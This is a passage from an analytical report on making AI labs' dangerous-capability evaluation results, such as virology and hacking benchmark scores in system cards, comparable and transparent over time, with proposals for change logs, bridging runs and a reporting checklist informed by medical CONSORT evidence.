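
Sol's scores show that skill at biological design rose on one test and hardly moved on the other two. A reader who saw only the tests for the lower threshold might have guessed that the change was bigger, because OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which raised some of those scores.

Listing changed tests takes little effort, but databases can't yet collect the information. The Evaluation Cards website has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or replaced, but in June 2026 Reuel and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark. Labs could also announce changes in advance. In September, Anthropic reported its test of getting DNA orders past screening and warned that it intended to drop the test from future cards, which gives outsiders time to plan for the gap.

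The change logs that labs publish today contain some of the information a machine-readable log would need. The table shows one real entry from each of two logs.

| Field | Anthropic, Mythos 5 card | OpenAI, Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 11, 2026 | September 22, 2026 |
| Test | Vending-Bench | HealthBench |
| What changed | Effort level of Fable 5's best result | Astra's scores |
| Old value | Maximum | Blank |
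| New value | High | Blank in the log; the card's main text has it |
| Reason | Blank, beyond the word "corrected" | A misconfiguration |

Anthropic gives both values and OpenAI gives the reason. If every entry had all six fields, a program could find each affected number in other people's tables and replace it.

### One result, filled in

Astra's score on the Virology Capabilities Test is a good example for a full record because OpenAI describes this test more thoroughly than many others. The status column refers to the text of the card.

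| Item | What OpenAI gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | The name GPT-6 Astra, with no snapshot for this test. The refusals show that the model's safety training was active, but OpenAI doesn't mention filters | Partly filled |
| Test version, subset and number of questions | 322 questions from SecureBio, with no version number | Partly filled |
| Harness, effort and attempts | Only a general remark that OpenAI tried various scaffolds and prompts | **Blank** |
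| Grading method | Credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one; a second score counts refusals as successes | Filled |
| Score with its uncertainty | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals as successes; no margin of error | Partly filled |
| Threshold status and grounds | High, as a precaution. The warning line for this test is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile | Filled |
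| Bridging run | No earlier model's score | **Blank** |
| Tests added, changed or dropped | Three biology tests added and two retired, with reasons | Filled |
| Change log | Dated but in prose; no entry concerns this test | Partly filled |

The accompanying chart appears to plot scores against cost, since a note beneath it is about estimated costs. Readers may be able to estimate some of the missing values from the chart, but they would have to guess which setting produced the 55.78%.

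The version number matters because SecureBio now has a second version of the test. SecureBio got almost the same score for Astra on both, 57.8% and 57.7%, but another model's scores might differ more. OpenAI appears to have used the first version, based on its description of the expert baseline.

A reader can partly reconstruct the number of runs from the published scores. OpenAI's score of 55.78% on 322 questions equals 179.6 successes, which isn't a whole number. If every run used all 322 questions, the score must be an average, and five is the smallest number of runs that reproduces both published percentages (898 and 1,016 successes out of 1,610). Readers shouldn't have to work this out, because stating the number of runs takes only a few words. OpenAI already reports similar details elsewhere, giving 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak test and the number of attempts for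 SRE-Bench.

Anthropic's 58% on the same test may come from a different version of Mythos 5.1 than the one it released. Anthropic says several of its CB-1 scores come from an earlier version without the usual refusals, whereas OpenAI's 55.78% comes from a model that refused about 24 questions. Anthropic had also just updated its virology test to support newer models' effort settings, and judged the results comparable to those from the old software. If Anthropic's record included one model's scores on both the old and new software, readers could check that judgement.

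### What the items cost

A lab can report six of the nine items in a sentence or a short list each: the model and safeguards, the test, the setup, the grading, the threshold status and the changed tests. The lab already has this information because it needed it to run the test. A machine-readable change log takes some work to set up and then needs one line for each correction.

Measuring uncertainty is also inexpensive. A lab can use the answers it already has to calculate the margin of error that comes from a limited number of questions. To measure how much scores vary between runs, it has to repeat the test, but repeating a question-and-answer test costs little. If a model wrote 20,000 tokens for each of the 322 virology questions, a generous allowance, one run would produce about 6.4 million tokens. At $40 per million, the price Anthropic announced for output from Fable 5.2 and Mythos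 5.2, that comes to about $260, or $1,300 for five runs. A bridging run of the previous model would cost about the same again.

Tests of AI agents are much more expensive. ARC Prize spent between $19,000 and $26,000 on each of its best runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A lab that replaced ten tests this expensive at once might pay about $250,000 to run its previous model on the new ones. Staff time in the weeks before a launch is probably scarcer than money, so a reasonable rule would let labs add these bridging results within a month or two and record them in the change log.

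For the largest trials, running the older model on the whole trial may not be worth it. Astra could use up to 64 subagents in its 41-hour attack on a browser. A lab could instead run the older model on part of such a trial, or state that it has no comparison.

Comparing human ratings across releases requires having some of the same people judge both models. Biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic rated the newer model equal to or lower than the older one. Their ratings are more informative than a comparison of averages from two different panels, because experts can differ a great deal. For example, two of Anthropic's chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4.

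### Could the details help attackers?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has considered what developers can safely publish about biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, models tested, general methods, type of participants, results on public benchmarks, main findings, limitations |
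| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods and interpretation, ways of enhancing the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for fixing the problem, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

Most of the nine items fit in Tier 1. The harness is harder to place because the Frontier Model Forum counts scaffolding as a way of enhancing a model and puts the details in Tier 2. Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough consensus to move them to Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation or general principles such as tool use. The minimum set has about the same level of detail. It includes the harness's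 name, the tools, the effort setting and the number of attempts, but not the prompts that drew out a dangerous answer.

The tiers can also shift with the results, which is more of a problem for trends. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only an overall risk level. Some of the Forum's experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both positions make sense for a single report, but a developer that followed both would publish a detailed series of results up to the threshold and very little afterwards.

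A lab could avoid most of that loss by marking a field "withheld" instead of leaving it out, and by naming an outside body that has seen the contents, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. Readers could then tell whether an omission was deliberate, and the outside body could confirm that the setup hadn't changed since the last report.

### Do published tests spoil or go stale?

The minimum set includes the number of questions and the version of the test, but not the questions themselves. Labs can therefore keep the questions private, which matters because later models may learn the answers in training if they are published. OpenAI has never published the 60-question test of practical laboratory know-how it wrote with the company Gryphon Scientific, but its card gives the test's length, format, expert baseline and grading. STREAM and the Forum both call for a sample question, which helps readers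 judge a test's relevance but isn't needed to follow a trend.

A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, as the history of hacking benchmarks shows, so the conventions shouldn't name any tests. They should require a lab that replaces a test to link the old results to the new ones, most easily by reporting both tests for one release. OpenAI did this with a test in which models design DNA sequences that bind to certain proteins. OpenAI distrusted the test because the answer key came from another AI model's predictions, so a high score might only mean that the model being tested had reproduced the other's mistakes. It still published final scores of 11.27% for Astra and 13.7% for Sol beside the results of the replacement tests.

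Labs can also update a test and put the date in its name. OpenAI calls its updated version of ExploitBench "Internal Port (June–August 2026)", after the months in which the flaws became public. A reader who sees different months in a later version's name will know not to join the two scores in one trend without a bridging run.

### Would labs still choose flattering setups?

Labs would probably choose test conditions and comparisons that favor their own models. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI published a comparison of hacking skills based on an internal benchmark that outsiders couldn't see. The trade publication R&D World reported that Astra's results came from a special form of access, Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration. McCaslin and colleagues also cite cases in which companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with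 rivals' outdated scores.

A record makes the choice visible and limits what a lab gains from it, though it can't remove the incentive. If a lab that builds a better harness has to rerun its previous model with it, part of the apparent improvement disappears. The entry for attempts should also state whether the score is the best of several. OpenAI discloses that Astra scored 0.40 on the test of protein mutations, that a version without refusal training scored 0.35, and that its table shows the higher score.

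Comparisons between labs would remain weaker than comparisons within one lab, because each lab would still tune the setup to its own model. Labs could reduce the problem by publishing a second score from a plain setup they all agree on, as ARC Prize did when it tested Astra with two harnesses.

### What a checklist did for medical trials

Labs might also fill in the fields without making their reports more informative. Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists take effort to complete, repeat work already done for system cards, and have had little uptake in the past. Medicine has tested this concern more thoroughly than any other field.

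CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. A group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published it in 1996, and revised it in 2001 and 2010. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't, on 27 measures of complete reporting. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of them, but only five of the differences were significant at the strict 1% level the team used. One was an overall score, and the other four were:

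| What the article explained adequately | How many times as often in endorsing journals | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How they chose the number of patients | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Why they ran the trial | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |

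The largest gains were in technical details that authors easily leave out, and the nine items for model reports are mostly of that kind. But none of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so journals that endorse a checklist may have had more careful editors to begin with. Turner and colleagues also found that reporting in endorsing journals was still unsatisfactory, and that journals did not clearly tell authors what endorsement required.

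A later survey, *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, found a similar pattern in trials of one type of dietary fibre. Reporting was significantly better from 2010 onwards for 15 of 36 items. The sample was too small to measure the gains precisely. For one item, the odds of adequate reporting could plausibly have risen by a factor of anywhere from about 2 to 709. Reporting might also have improved without CONSORT.

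A randomised experiment gave a more discouraging result. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require authors to submit the checklist. Authors revising an article got either a checklist tailored to their trial or only a tool for drawing a diagram of patient numbers. Articles in the checklist group reported 51% of the most important items, compared with 47% in the other group. The 95% interval for the difference was −2 to 10 points, which ruled out the 15-point gain the team had hoped for but not a modest one.

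Several problems help to explain the weak effect. Authors received the checklist only after they had written their articles. In more than a fifth of the articles analysed, they chose the wrong additions to the checklist for their type of trial. Journals also sent in many manuscripts that didn't report randomised trials, the main reason Hopewell and colleagues had to exclude 39% of the sample.

A medical journal can refuse an incomplete article, but labs publish their own system cards, so nobody can send one back. CONSORT is also meant to make reports of single trials complete, so experience with it is little guide to whether a checklist can keep a series of results comparable. Other differences would make a checklist easier to use. Thousands of research teams write trial reports, while a handful of labs write the most important system cards, and they do so several times a year. A small team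 could check every card, and the labs' staff would soon learn the format. Testing software could also fill in much of the record during the test, so nobody would have to remember the settings afterwards.

The medical evidence suggests that endorsement alone would improve reporting modestly at best. If labs only promised to follow the nine items, the fields that are blank for Astra's virology score might well stay blank. Someone would have to check the records and publish the gaps.

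### Who could maintain the conventions?

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Labs already share tests and sensitive details through it | Its members would write the rules for their own reports |
| Evaluators, such as the AI Evaluator Forum or the coalition behind Evaluation Cards | They use the records and notice what is missing | They can't oblige labs to take part, and some depend on labs for access |
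| Standards bodies and government institutes, such as NIST and the international network | Regulators and companies in many countries can adopt their documents | They work slowly; NIST's draft guide from January still seems to be a draft |
| Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office | They can require a record and see confidential reports | Their rules are hard to change and stop at the border |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the best record of getting labs to use the same test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on dangerous skills, uses the Virology Capabilities Test because Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 described it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The Forum is also a natural place for labs to exchange Tier 2 details. But its members benefit from flattering comparisons, so it shouldn't decide alone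 which fields are compulsory.

Evaluators are better placed to maintain the format. Reuel and colleagues have set up a process in which anyone can propose changes to Evaluation Cards and different kinds of users decide by consensus. They are also in contact with the American and British government institutes. Their format already has room for most of the first five items, and they could add fields for threshold grounds, bridging runs and change-log entries. But they avoid grades and pass marks, so someone else would have to press labs that leave fields empty.

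Regulators could supply that pressure without writing the format themselves. A law could require large developers to publish a record in a recognised public format. It could leave evaluators to update the format, with a government institute confirming each new version. This would avoid CONSORT's main weakness. The people who wrote its checklist depended on journals to enforce it, and many journals didn't.

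The virology test would be a sensible place to start. OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio all run it on current models, and their latest scores are within about two points of each other. To make those scores comparable, the three would have to agree on the version of the test, the effort setting, the number of runs, how to treat refusals, and whether to test the released model or one without safety training. They could then run one older model from each lab under the same rules, which would probably cost a few thousand dollars.
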